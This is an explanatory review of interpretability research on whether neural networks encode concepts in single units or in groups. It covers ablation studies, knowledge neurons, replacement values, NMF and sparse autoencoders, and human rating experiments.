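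For a group of 16 units, an experimenter could remove each unit alone, then remove all 16, then keep each unit while removing the other 15. This takes only 33 runs of the network for each set of images. Measuring the target unit's activation would be better than measuring classification accuracy, because accuracy hides gradual effects, as in the bee example. If the units are copies, removing one should barely change the activation, and keeping one should be enough to maintain it. If the network needs them jointly, removing one should cause most of the change that removing all 16 causes, and keeping one should preserve little of the activation. Cao and colleagues report no such comparison for their groups.

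The study's correlations between single units' scores and the effects of removing them offer a hint about whether units have backups. If most core units had perfect backups, removing one would have little effect however high its score, and the correlation would be weak. The near-perfect correlations in some layers of ResNet50 make perfect backups unlikely there, but they are consistent with the middle row of the table, in which every unit adds its share.

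Researchers in other fields have made the comparison. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2015), a study of how a worm's nervous system is wired, compares the effect of removing two neurons together with the effects of removing each alone. In a later simulation, *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019), removing both neurons had an effect in 57 of the more than 33,000 pairs whose neurons made no difference individually. Removing neurons one at a time would miss these 57 pairs.

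The results also need careful interpretation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines a network trained on data from individual cells and tests triplets of its learned features in all seven combinations. In earlier work on 20 pairs, the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the study calls redundancy. In the table, however, the joint effect is smaller than the sum when both units are needed (1 against 1 + 1) and larger when the units are perfect backups for each other (1 against 0 + 0). "Redundancy" can also mean that two removals damage the same things, which is different from one unit being able to replace the other.

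The answer may also depend on training. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased redundancy in small networks that learned logic gates. Units that carried information mainly in combination with others remained critical for tasks that require combining inputs.

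### A group score that depends on group size

Cao and colleagues do propose a measure of how confidently a network detects a group's concept in an image. For each unit in the group, they divide its activation by its highest activation in the dataset. The score M is the geometric mean of these fractions. With n units and fractions p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>:

M = exp[(log p<sub>1</sub> + … + log p<sub>n</sub>)/n]

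The NeurFlow paper says that the score is high when all units are strongly active and almost zero if any unit has a low activation. The second claim is true if a unit is exactly at zero, but otherwise a large group can score fairly high even when one unit is nearly inactive. If 15 units are at 0.8 and one is at 0.01, the score is 0.61. With four units at 0.8 and one at 0.01, it is 0.33, and with one of each, it is 0.09.

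In the appendix, Cao and colleagues treat the score's sensitivity to a single weak unit as a fault, because one outlier can distort the result. In practice, they use only the five units closest to the centre of the group. This sensibly makes the score more robust, but it weakens the link to the hypothesis. If the network needed every member of the group, an inactive member would justify a low score.

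### Groups from classifiers and groups from single roots

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, look for groups differently, starting from a hierarchy of concepts in which a husky is also a canine, a mammal and an animal. They find the regions of a layer's feature maps that matter for each concept and train a linear classifier to separate them from other regions. They then estimate each unit's Shapley value, which is roughly the average difference the unit makes when it joins random sets of other units. They call units "collaborative" if they contribute to the same concept and "multimodal" if they contribute to several, a use of the term unrelated to combining images and text. In VGG-19, for example, unit 445 contributes most to animals, vertebrates, mammals and carnivores, while unit 199 contributes to both birds and cars.

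A Shapley value includes what a unit adds in combination with others, but it doesn't show how the units combine. In the table of three cases above, each unit would again get 0.5 in every row. HINT also retrains its classifiers on different sets of units without changing the network, so it measures what a classifier can read from the units.

Its most informative result is a comparison with random units. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers for "animal" on a share of a layer's units and used them to locate birds in photographs. The table gives the percentage of birds they located correctly, first with the highest-scoring units and then with random ones:

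| Share of units | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6 / 56.2 | 60.2 / 4.7 | 49.0 / 14.2 |
| 20% | 65.2 / 58.4 | 67.1 / 35.9 | 55.8 / 34.2 |
| 40% | 61.3 / 60.5 | 77.3 / 68.6 | 52.8 / 48.1 |
| 80% | 64.8 / 61.5 | 80.2 / 76.5 | 56.2 / 53.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that units in VGG-16 work more independently than those in ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and that few units in VGG-16 are responsible for "animal". The results with random units suggest otherwise. In VGG-16, about 51 random units out of 512 did nearly as well as the best 51, so information about animals must be spread over many units that can stand in for one another. In ResNet-50, the best 102 units did far better than 102 random ones, so the information is more concentrated, though adding units still helped. Because the smallest sets had about 50 units, the test doesn't show how much any single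 unit matters.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, begin with one image and find the units that it activates unusually strongly, in the top 1% across all images. Each of these root units starts its own circuit, which grows upwards towards the output. A unit in the next layer joins if it passes two tests:

- Its activation must fall sharply when the researchers set the lower unit to zero. They divide each fall by the sum of all falls in the layer to get the sensitivity score.
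- The images that most activate the lower unit must also tend to be among those that most activate the upper unit. The semantic flow score is the share of images that overlap.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, ResNet50 yielded 17 circuits, including ones that Kwon and colleagues describe as sky, flags and a clock. Their sensitivity score measures the effect of removing one unit, as in the "one unit removed" column in the table of three cases. They say they remove units one at a time because there are too many combinations to test. If either of two units is enough, removing one has no effect and the method misses the connection. Integrated gradients would give each unit 0.5, so running both scores on the same units would help to identify backups without testing every combination.

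Kwon and colleagues then tested the circuits by removing their units. Across four convolutional networks, the average class output fell from 18.2 to 9.6. It fell only to 15.9 when they removed the same number of random units, and to 16.6 when they removed units outside the circuits. As with NeurFlow, this shows that the units matter together, but not how much of the drop would come from removing a root unit alone. The researchers also acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several circuits, especially with strict thresholds, so a circuit may not be the whole code for a concept.

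### Which results extend to Transformers

The three studies cover different architectures:

| Study | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | ResNet50, GoogLeNet | none |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 | none |
| Kwon and colleagues | VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, MobileNetV3 | ViT-B/32, Swin, CLIP's image encoder |

In Transformers, Kwon and colleagues trace hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5% in ViT-B/32, from 81.9% to 36.9% in Swin, and from 62.2% to 23.8% in CLIP. Removing the same number of random units lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points and that of the other two by less than one. As in convolutional networks, then, small parts of the feed-forward layers matter far more for a given image than others do. For both architectures, it remains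 unclear whether single units or combinations of units produce this effect.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) automatically finds the connections in a vision Transformer that are sufficient for a task such as classification. Its circuits link whole components of the model, rather than groups of units, through the residual stream.

Cao and colleagues leave other architectures to future work. They suggest first deciding what counts as a unit, for example a hidden value or an attention head, and then applying the same steps. The residual stream would complicate the search for core units, because the units that define a feed-forward unit's concept may be several blocks below it, and searching only the nearest block could miss them. NeurFlow also starts from the output unit for a class. An image encoder trained to match captions has no such unit, so researchers would have to start from something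 else, such as the similarity between an image and the phrase "a photo of a bee".

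## Switching units off: single units against groups

Masking a whole group of units, as Cao and colleagues did with NeurFlow, shows that the group matters but not how much each unit contributes. Other researchers have removed units one at a time or removed progressively more of them. The first of these experiments used convolutional networks, and two early studies seemed to contradict each other.

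### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend most on units that respond to a single class. They tested a small network without convolutions that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's mean activation for its best class with its mean for all the others:

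selectivity = (μ<sub>best</sub> − μ<sub>others</sub>) / (μ<sub>best</sub> + μ<sub>others</sub>)

The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet scored 0.92 on this scale. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective channels did less harm than removing others. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggest that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm performance.

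But they measured selectivity only for classes, and they say their results may not apply to units selective for features. A channel that detects wheels helps recognise cars, buses and bicycles, so its selectivity for any one of these classes may be low.

### Damage to one class in 365

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the effect on each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

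These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Each scene class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by about 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset it. For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The largest loss was 50 points, yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. As before, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

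The largest of 365 per-class losses will be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's axes at random, setting one rotated coordinate to zero and rotating back. Removing these random directions did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing units did. Units therefore have an advantage over random directions for removal as well as for detection.

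A unit's preferred class still does not reliably predict which class will be damaged when the unit is switched off, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity scores. It was right for only 38% of units in networks it had not seen, though that is far above chance with 365 classes.

### From one unit to twenty

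Zhou and colleagues also removed channels in sequence, at each step choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five channels lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels had a negligible effect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did a similar experiment on the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They ranked the channels by how much damage removing each one alone caused on training images, then removed sets of them and tested the network on other images. For single classes, they measured how well the network distinguished the class from all others, with chance at 50%.

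| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" against all other classes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four channels account for more than half of the network's advantage over chance on ski resorts, and 20 account for nearly all of it. Other classes show the same pattern. Removing each class's 20 most important channels left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

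The four channels for ski resorts each detect a different concept, namely snow, mountains, houses and trees. The layer is thus distributed with respect to scenes and fairly local with respect to objects, like Plaut and McClelland's letter layer, which was distributed with respect to words. Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that matter to many classes match labelled concepts best, so a measure of selectivity for single classes would underrate them.

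Many channels can also match one kind of object. *GAN Dissection* (2018) studied image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures, and found that 31 of the 512 channels in one layer matched tables or parts of tables. In a layer of another generator, 65 channels matched sofas. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed and the walls behind the trees appeared. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other channels must also help to draw trees. Forcing 20 door channels to a high value added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, which shows that a group's effect depends on what the rest of the layer represents.

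Training can change how many units an experimenter has to remove to impair a network. Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing any one channel from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most, and fewer channels matched labelled concepts. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by copying information to just enough other units. In their networks that had memorised random labels, accuracy fell little until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training, and then fell quickly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also cites redundancy to explain why selective units seemed unimportant in experiments that removed them one at a time but mildly useful in experiments that removed many.

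### What takes the place of the missing activation

An experimenter who removes a unit has to replace its activation with another value, and the choice of value can reverse the result. Suppose two units each have activation 1 when an image shows stripes and 0 when it doesn't, and 60% of images show stripes. In one network, the next unit fires if their sum exceeds 0.5, so either unit is enough. In another, the threshold is 1.5, so both must be active. The table gives the percentage of striped and of plain images that make the next unit fire.

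| Replacement | Either is enough (striped / plain) | Both are needed (striped / plain) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| one unit set to 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| both set to 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| one set to its mean, 0.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| both set to their mean | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| one takes its value from a random image | 100 / 60 | 60 / 0 |
| both take their values from the same random image | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |

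Zeroing distinguishes the two networks correctly, because setting one unit to zero abolishes the next unit's response only in the network where that response needs both units. Mean replacement gives nearly the opposite impression, because replacing one unit has no effect in that network but makes the next unit respond wrongly to every plain image in the network where either unit is enough.

All three methods can create activations that no image produces. Setting one unit to zero on a striped image gives the pair (0, 1), which never occurs naturally because the two units always agree. Neither unit ever takes the mean value, 0.6. Values from another image are realistic for each unit, and if both come from the same image, the pair is realistic too. The next unit then fires equally often whether or not the image has stripes, as it should when information about stripes is removed. But the borrowed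 pair can still conflict with the rest of the layer, for instance by indicating stripes in a photograph of a lake.

Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its mean harmed performance more than setting it to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. A likely reason is that many channels output zero on most images after a ReLU. If a channel has activation 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.5. Setting the channel to zero changes its activation on only 5% of images, whereas setting it to 0.5 changes its activation on all of them.

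In other cases, setting a unit to zero is misleading. Suppose the next unit fires when the sum of a stripe unit and a helper unit exceeds 1.5, and the helper has activation 1 on every image. Zeroing the helper removes the response to stripes, just as zeroing the stripe unit does, although the helper carries no information. Replacing the helper's activation with its mean or with its value from another image would change nothing. A large effect from zeroing therefore shows that the network needs some value from the unit, but not that the unit encodes the concept. The affected output doesn't identify the concept either, since switching off a channel for beds affects the recognition of youth hostels.

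### A few units for each fact

The best-known removal experiments on language Transformers concern facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. It has 36,864 feed-forward units in 12 layers. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, they searched for "knowledge neurons" in four steps:

1. Write several differently worded prompts with the answer left blank.
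2. For each prompt, score every feed-forward unit at the blank with integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct answer as the output and zero as the baseline.
3. Keep the units that score at least 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only those that most of the prompts share, which should exclude units that respond to a particular wording.

This left an average of 4.13 units for each of 27,738 facts. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When units were chosen in the same way but ranked by activation, setting them to zero made almost no difference (1.5%). These units are a better control than the random units in the NeurFlow study because they are also very active.

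Dai and colleagues adjusted the share of prompts in step 4 until the average number of units for each relation was between two and five, so the procedure would find only a few units even if the model spread a fact across many. The drop in probability is modest. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, a 29% reduction would leave 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily remain its first choice. Most of the support for the answer must come from other feed-forward units or from attention.

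Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 units on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some units may therefore represent the relation rather than the particular fact, which would be a case of composition.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the weights through which these units affect later layers. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random units. But adding a word's vector to the outgoing weights of any unit active on the prompt will promote that word. Without equally active units as a control, the edits don't show that the original units held the old fact.

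Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object that the method finds units for grammar just as readily. They applied it to BERT with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". One unit had a high score for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". Changing the activations shifted the probabilities of words but had a limited effect on which word the model preferred. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", often based on which words occur together, and not knowledge.

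The same paper also tested ROME, a related method that edits feed-forward weights. ROME failed two kinds of consistency test. A model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also complete the reverse statement to match, and after an edit about dentists it should treat "toothache" and "tooth pain" alike.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as "knowledge", which matters little for the choice between single units and groups. A unit that tracks whether a determiner is singular would be a good example of a local code for grammatical number. The weak effect on the model's choices is more relevant, because it suggests that other parts of the model carry the same information. Niu and colleagues used the same rule of two to five units, so their count has the same limitation as the original count.

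### Ranges within one unit

A polysemantic unit's concepts might still be distinguishable if each one produced activations of a different size. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this idea on BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output in the residual stream, not feed-forward units. For each topic or emotion, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate's activation. They set a coordinate to zero only when its activation was within 2.5σ of μ.

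They compared this with zeroing the same coordinates on every text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the class they tried to erase and for the other classes. AG-News has four news topics and DBPedia has 14 categories of encyclopedia article.

| Model and texts | Whole coordinates zeroed (target / others) | Only values in range zeroed (target / others) |
|---|---|---|
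| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 / −15.5 | −84.9 / −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 / −15.4 | −78.2 / −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 / −66.0 | −93.5 / −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 / −91.2 | −98.6 / −66.3 |

Restricting the intervention to a range spares other classes, especially in GPT-2. But Haider and colleagues changed half of the coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, so their results apply to very large groups. The results are also weak evidence that each range represents a concept. If another class has the same spread, the range includes half of its activations when the two means are 2.5σ apart, and 93% when they are 1σ apart. Such slight differences would add up over hundreds of coordinates and make the intervention stronger on the target class, even if no single coordinate separated the classes well.

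The separation is often poor. For emotions in Llama, two classes in a coordinate overlapped by more than 75% in about 42% of comparisons, and by less than 25% in only 4%. BERT separated the classes much better on DBPedia, where the overlap was below 25% in 86% of comparisons.

Haider and colleagues call a coordinate polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the largest mean absolute activation for more than one class. The top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlap by more than 60%. But some coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values whatever the text, and they would be in both sets without encoding either class.

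The replacement value mattered here too. Zeroing whole coordinates in Llama raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 4.6 to 5.8 from a starting value of 7.0. Replacing them with a mean raised it by 7.4 to 8.8. Changing only the values in range raised it by about 1 with zeroing and by less than 0.7 with the mean. Some of the harm from removing whole coordinates is therefore general damage to the model rather than the loss of a particular concept.

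### Patterns that researchers can switch on

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, started with groups of units. They recorded the hidden states of LLaMA-3-8B wherever a word such as "cheese" appeared and averaged them. They kept the coordinates that stayed close to their average at every occurrence, and counted a new state as a match if those coordinates were close enough to their averages. For their example words, matches predicted whether the word was present in new text with few errors, and generally did so better than related sparse autoencoder features.

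When Wu and colleagues set these coordinates to their "cheese" values at one position in an unrelated prompt, the model began to write about cheese. When they set the coordinates to zero in a prompt likely to elicit the word, the model could avoid it. They give examples of both effects but no success rates.

The experiment shows that a pattern across many coordinates can be enough to introduce a concept, but not that the concept needs all of them. The selection keeps coordinates that are stable for "cheese", including any that have the same value for every other word. Copying a large enough set also means copying most of the model's state from a text about cheese, which should steer the model almost regardless of how it encodes concepts. Copying progressively smaller subsets would show how many coordinates are necessary, and copying random subsets of the same size would show whether the selection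 matters.

### Sparse circuits

The research organisation Transluce claims that the circuits of language models are sparse in the unit basis, which favours a more local reading. If a small fraction of the units is enough for a task, researchers could trace the computation without first learning a new set of directions. The claim need not conflict with the broad patterns that Wu and colleagues and Haider and colleagues found, because both groups studied the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates.

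Sparsity, however, concerns only how many units one task uses. A circuit of 50 units would be a tiny part of a language model, but each unit could also serve unrelated tasks, and removing any one could stop the circuit from working. To support the claim that the code is local, researchers would have to show that circuits for unrelated tasks share few units, and that individual units in a circuit have effects that match concepts people can name.

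## Learned directions and human judgement

The earlier experiments counted how many of a network's units each concept involves. Dictionary learning instead finds directions that describe the activations of a whole layer well, whether or not those directions align with individual units. If people understand the directions more easily than the units, that is some evidence that the layer stores concepts in groups of units. The strength of that evidence depends on how the method finds its directions.

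### Two ways to learn a dictionary

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts with a table A of activations, with one row for each image and one column for each unit. It approximates A with two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. The columns of the dictionary D are k directions, and the codes Z give the amount of each direction in each image. NMF chooses both tables to minimise the size of the error:

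‖A − ZD<sup>T</sup>‖

The reconstruction error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between A and its reconstruction. Because no values are negative, directions can add up but never cancel each other. The method also needs non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the codes with a small network. For a list of activations x, feature i has the activation

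f<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(e<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>)

where the encoder direction e<sub>i</sub> and the constant b<sub>i</sub> are learned. The SAE then rebuilds x by adding up decoder directions d<sub>i</sub> of length 1, each multiplied by f<sub>i</sub>, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ × (the sum of all f<sub>i</sub>), which favours codes with few active features. A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest feature activations. SAEs usually have many more features than the layer has units, so they can in principle separate concepts in superposition.

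The layer with pairs from the first section shows what the penalty does. Stripes give the activations (1, 1, 0), wheels (0, 1, 1) and grass (1, 0, 1). Two dictionaries with three directions each reproduce every image perfectly:

| Dictionary | Code for stripes | Error | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three unit axes | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| one direction per concept | 1.41, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

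The NMF objective favours neither, but the SAE's penalty favours the second. The example also shows that the number of units in a feature can mean the number the encoder reads or the number the decoder writes to. The encoder can compute the stripe feature from three units by multiplying the sum from the first section, unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3, by 0.71. The decoder rebuilds the activations with (0.71, 0.71, 0), which involves only two units.

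### Choosing the matching image

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units and NMF directions in three online experiments. They used 80 units from ResNet50, spread over 43 layers, and 80 from VGG16, spread over 11. For each unit, they found a direction to compare it with:

1. Take the 300 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most.
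2. Apply NMF to the whole layer's activations on these images, with ten directions.
3. Choose the direction that is the strongest of the ten on the largest number of images.
4. Rank 2,900 images by their activation along this direction. These are the 2,500 images that activate the original unit most and the 400 that activate it least.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit or a direction, nine contrasting images on the left, and two more in the middle. They then picked which of the two middle images shared a pattern with those on the right. Each participant did 40 trials, either all for units or all for directions. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

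Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people and analysed results from the 392 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and completion time. They report 16,835 responses, exactly 35 for each recruit, so this total apparently includes people they later excluded.

| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | weakest activation | 78.8% | 83.5% |
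| II | ResNet50 | weak activation, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | weak activation, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. If people either see the pattern or guess, 85.1% correct means they saw it in about 70% of trials, and 76.2% means about 52%. In VGG16, the same calculation gives 63% for directions and 54% for units. People therefore recognised patterns more often for directions, but they could recognise them for many units too.

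Experiment II controlled for a shortcut. In one trial of Experiment I, the contrasting images made it easy to conclude that the unit was not a monkey detector, so participants could solve the trial without finding the unit's pattern. For Experiments II and III, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories where necessary. They could not do this for one of the 80 ResNet50 units and left it out. The advantage of directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points with this control, whereas it should have shrunk if the shortcut had produced it. However, when Colin and colleagues looked through the trials, the control seemed to have worked only partly.

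Accuracy with directions correlated with layer depth, at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth, but that conclusion needs a test of the difference between the correlations, which they don't report. A rough calculation that treats units and directions as independent samples gives p-values of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.34 for VGG16, so it is plausible but uncertain that the advantage grows with depth.

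### What the comparison leaves open

Participants saw equally many images for units and directions, so the design avoids the main weakness of the FALCON study. But the directions had a different advantage, because all but the 400 weakest images in step 4 come from the 5% of the validation set that activates the original unit most. If a direction also responded strongly to unrelated images outside that 5%, participants would never see them. Ranking the whole validation set by each direction would show whether the directions are as coherent as they seem.

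Colin and colleagues also did not compare the learned directions with other combinations of units. Images with similar activations on many channels tend to look alike, whichever channels those are. They could have shuffled each direction's weights at random among the layer's channels. If people did worse with the shuffled directions, that would show that the learned combination itself matters. Without that control, the result shows only that people recognise one kind of combination more easily than single channels, not that the network encodes concepts along the learned directions.

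Colin and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They tested only two networks, and they learned a separate small dictionary around each unit, so the result may not hold for a dictionary of the whole layer.

### How concentrated a direction is

To measure how many units a direction draws on, Colin and colleagues used an index that Patrik Hoyer introduced in 2004. For a direction d in a layer with p units, it is:

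H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖<sub>1</sub>/‖d‖<sub>2</sub>) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖<sub>2</sub> is the direction's length. In four dimensions, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, because all the weight is on one unit. The score falls to about 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0), 0.27 for (1, 1, 1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1).

The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer with 512 channels, a direction with equal weights on 195 of them would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on 166 would score 0.45. A direction with random positive weights (the absolute values of normally distributed numbers) would score about 0.21. The learned directions are thus more concentrated than random ones, but still far from single channels.

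Detecting the same concepts may take far fewer channels. Fong and Vedaldi found that 8 to 16 channels of AlexNet were enough to locate most parts and objects. NMF has to reproduce the layer's whole activation, so it gives weight to every channel that tends to be active on the chosen images, including channels that don't help detect the concept.

Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower score as a sign of more superposition, but it could have other causes. If images of one kind activate a third of a layer's channels, an NMF direction for those images will involve about a third of the channels, even if the layer encodes no more concepts than it has units. The index also depends on the layer's width, which can affect comparisons between networks. Equal weights on ten units score 0.69 in a layer of 64 channels and 0.95 in one of 2,048.

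With directions, ResNet50 looked easier to understand than VGG16 (people scored 85.1% against 81.5%), but with units there was no significant difference. ResNet50's directions were also less concentrated than VGG16's, so a direction doesn't need to be close to a single unit for people to recognise its pattern.

### Features and units in language models

In an earlier comparison, described in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 feed-forward units of a one-layer Transformer language model, and mainly examined a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of the researchers scored examples from 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activations, because the strongest ones alone can hide a unit's other meanings. The median score for units was 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis.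 The median for features was 12, and any score above 8 meant quite interpretable.

Features also did better than units in automated tests. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or unit, then used it to predict which words the feature or unit would make more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, compared with 50% by chance.

One feature responded to text in Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Its direction had weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 of the 512 units, and the three largest in magnitude were negative. No unit matched the feature, so someone who inspected only units would have missed it. The unit most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a tiny part.

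More recent results are more favourable to units, at least in later layers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 dictionaries for models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the encoder and decoder directions of each transcoder feature with those of the most similar unit. They called the feature a "neuron feature" if both cosines exceeded about 0.6 or 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so such a feature can still differ noticeably from its unit, but random directions in a large model are almost never that close.

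In late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest. They were active much more often than other features and accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In early layers of the four-billion-parameter Gemma model, their share was close to zero. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who found units that mixed many phrases in early layers and units that responded to single contexts in middle layers.

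These results need not contradict the 2023 ratings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that units were about as coherent as transcoder features when they tested only the strongest activations, but noticeably less coherent when they sampled the whole range, as Bricken and colleagues had done. Neuron features were also active only about a third as often as their units. The simplest explanation is that a late unit often has one clear meaning when it is strongly active and a mixture of other meanings when it is weakly active, and that the transcoder feature captures the clear meaning.

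Learned features were much better than single units for rare, specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature and the best unit for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most activated the chosen feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The text that most activated the chosen unit almost never did, even though the units separated examples with and without the phrase nearly perfectly in a probing test.

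Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some earlier comparisons put units at an unfair disadvantage by treating the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, which are those of the residual stream, as its "neurons". When they used the block's hidden units instead, they needed about a hundredth as many to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular or a plural verb.

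They also improved the method for scoring units. With the new method, about 200 units were enough to account for nearly the full effect, about the same number as with SAE features. In separate tests, they set all the other units to their mean activations and set the chosen units to theirs. The results are strong evidence that units can serve as parts of an explanation for this task. They don't show that each of the 200 units stands for one concept, and a unit used at two positions in the sentence is counted twice.

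### Does the network use the directions?

A direction's top images can be coherent simply because the images fall into natural groups, regardless of how the network uses that direction. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by training an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. It found many features for single tokens but few others that they could make sense of. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights could still score highly in automatic tests of interpretability. Such scores therefore aren't enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

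Colin and colleagues answered this objection by computing importance scores for directions and units, multiplying the activation of each by the gradient of the class output. The scores did not differ significantly in ResNet50 and were slightly higher for directions in VGG16. This rules out that the directions people judged were irrelevant to the output. But a direction's score is the sum of contributions from all its units, so a direction that includes a third of the layer's units can score highly even if the network never uses those units as a group.

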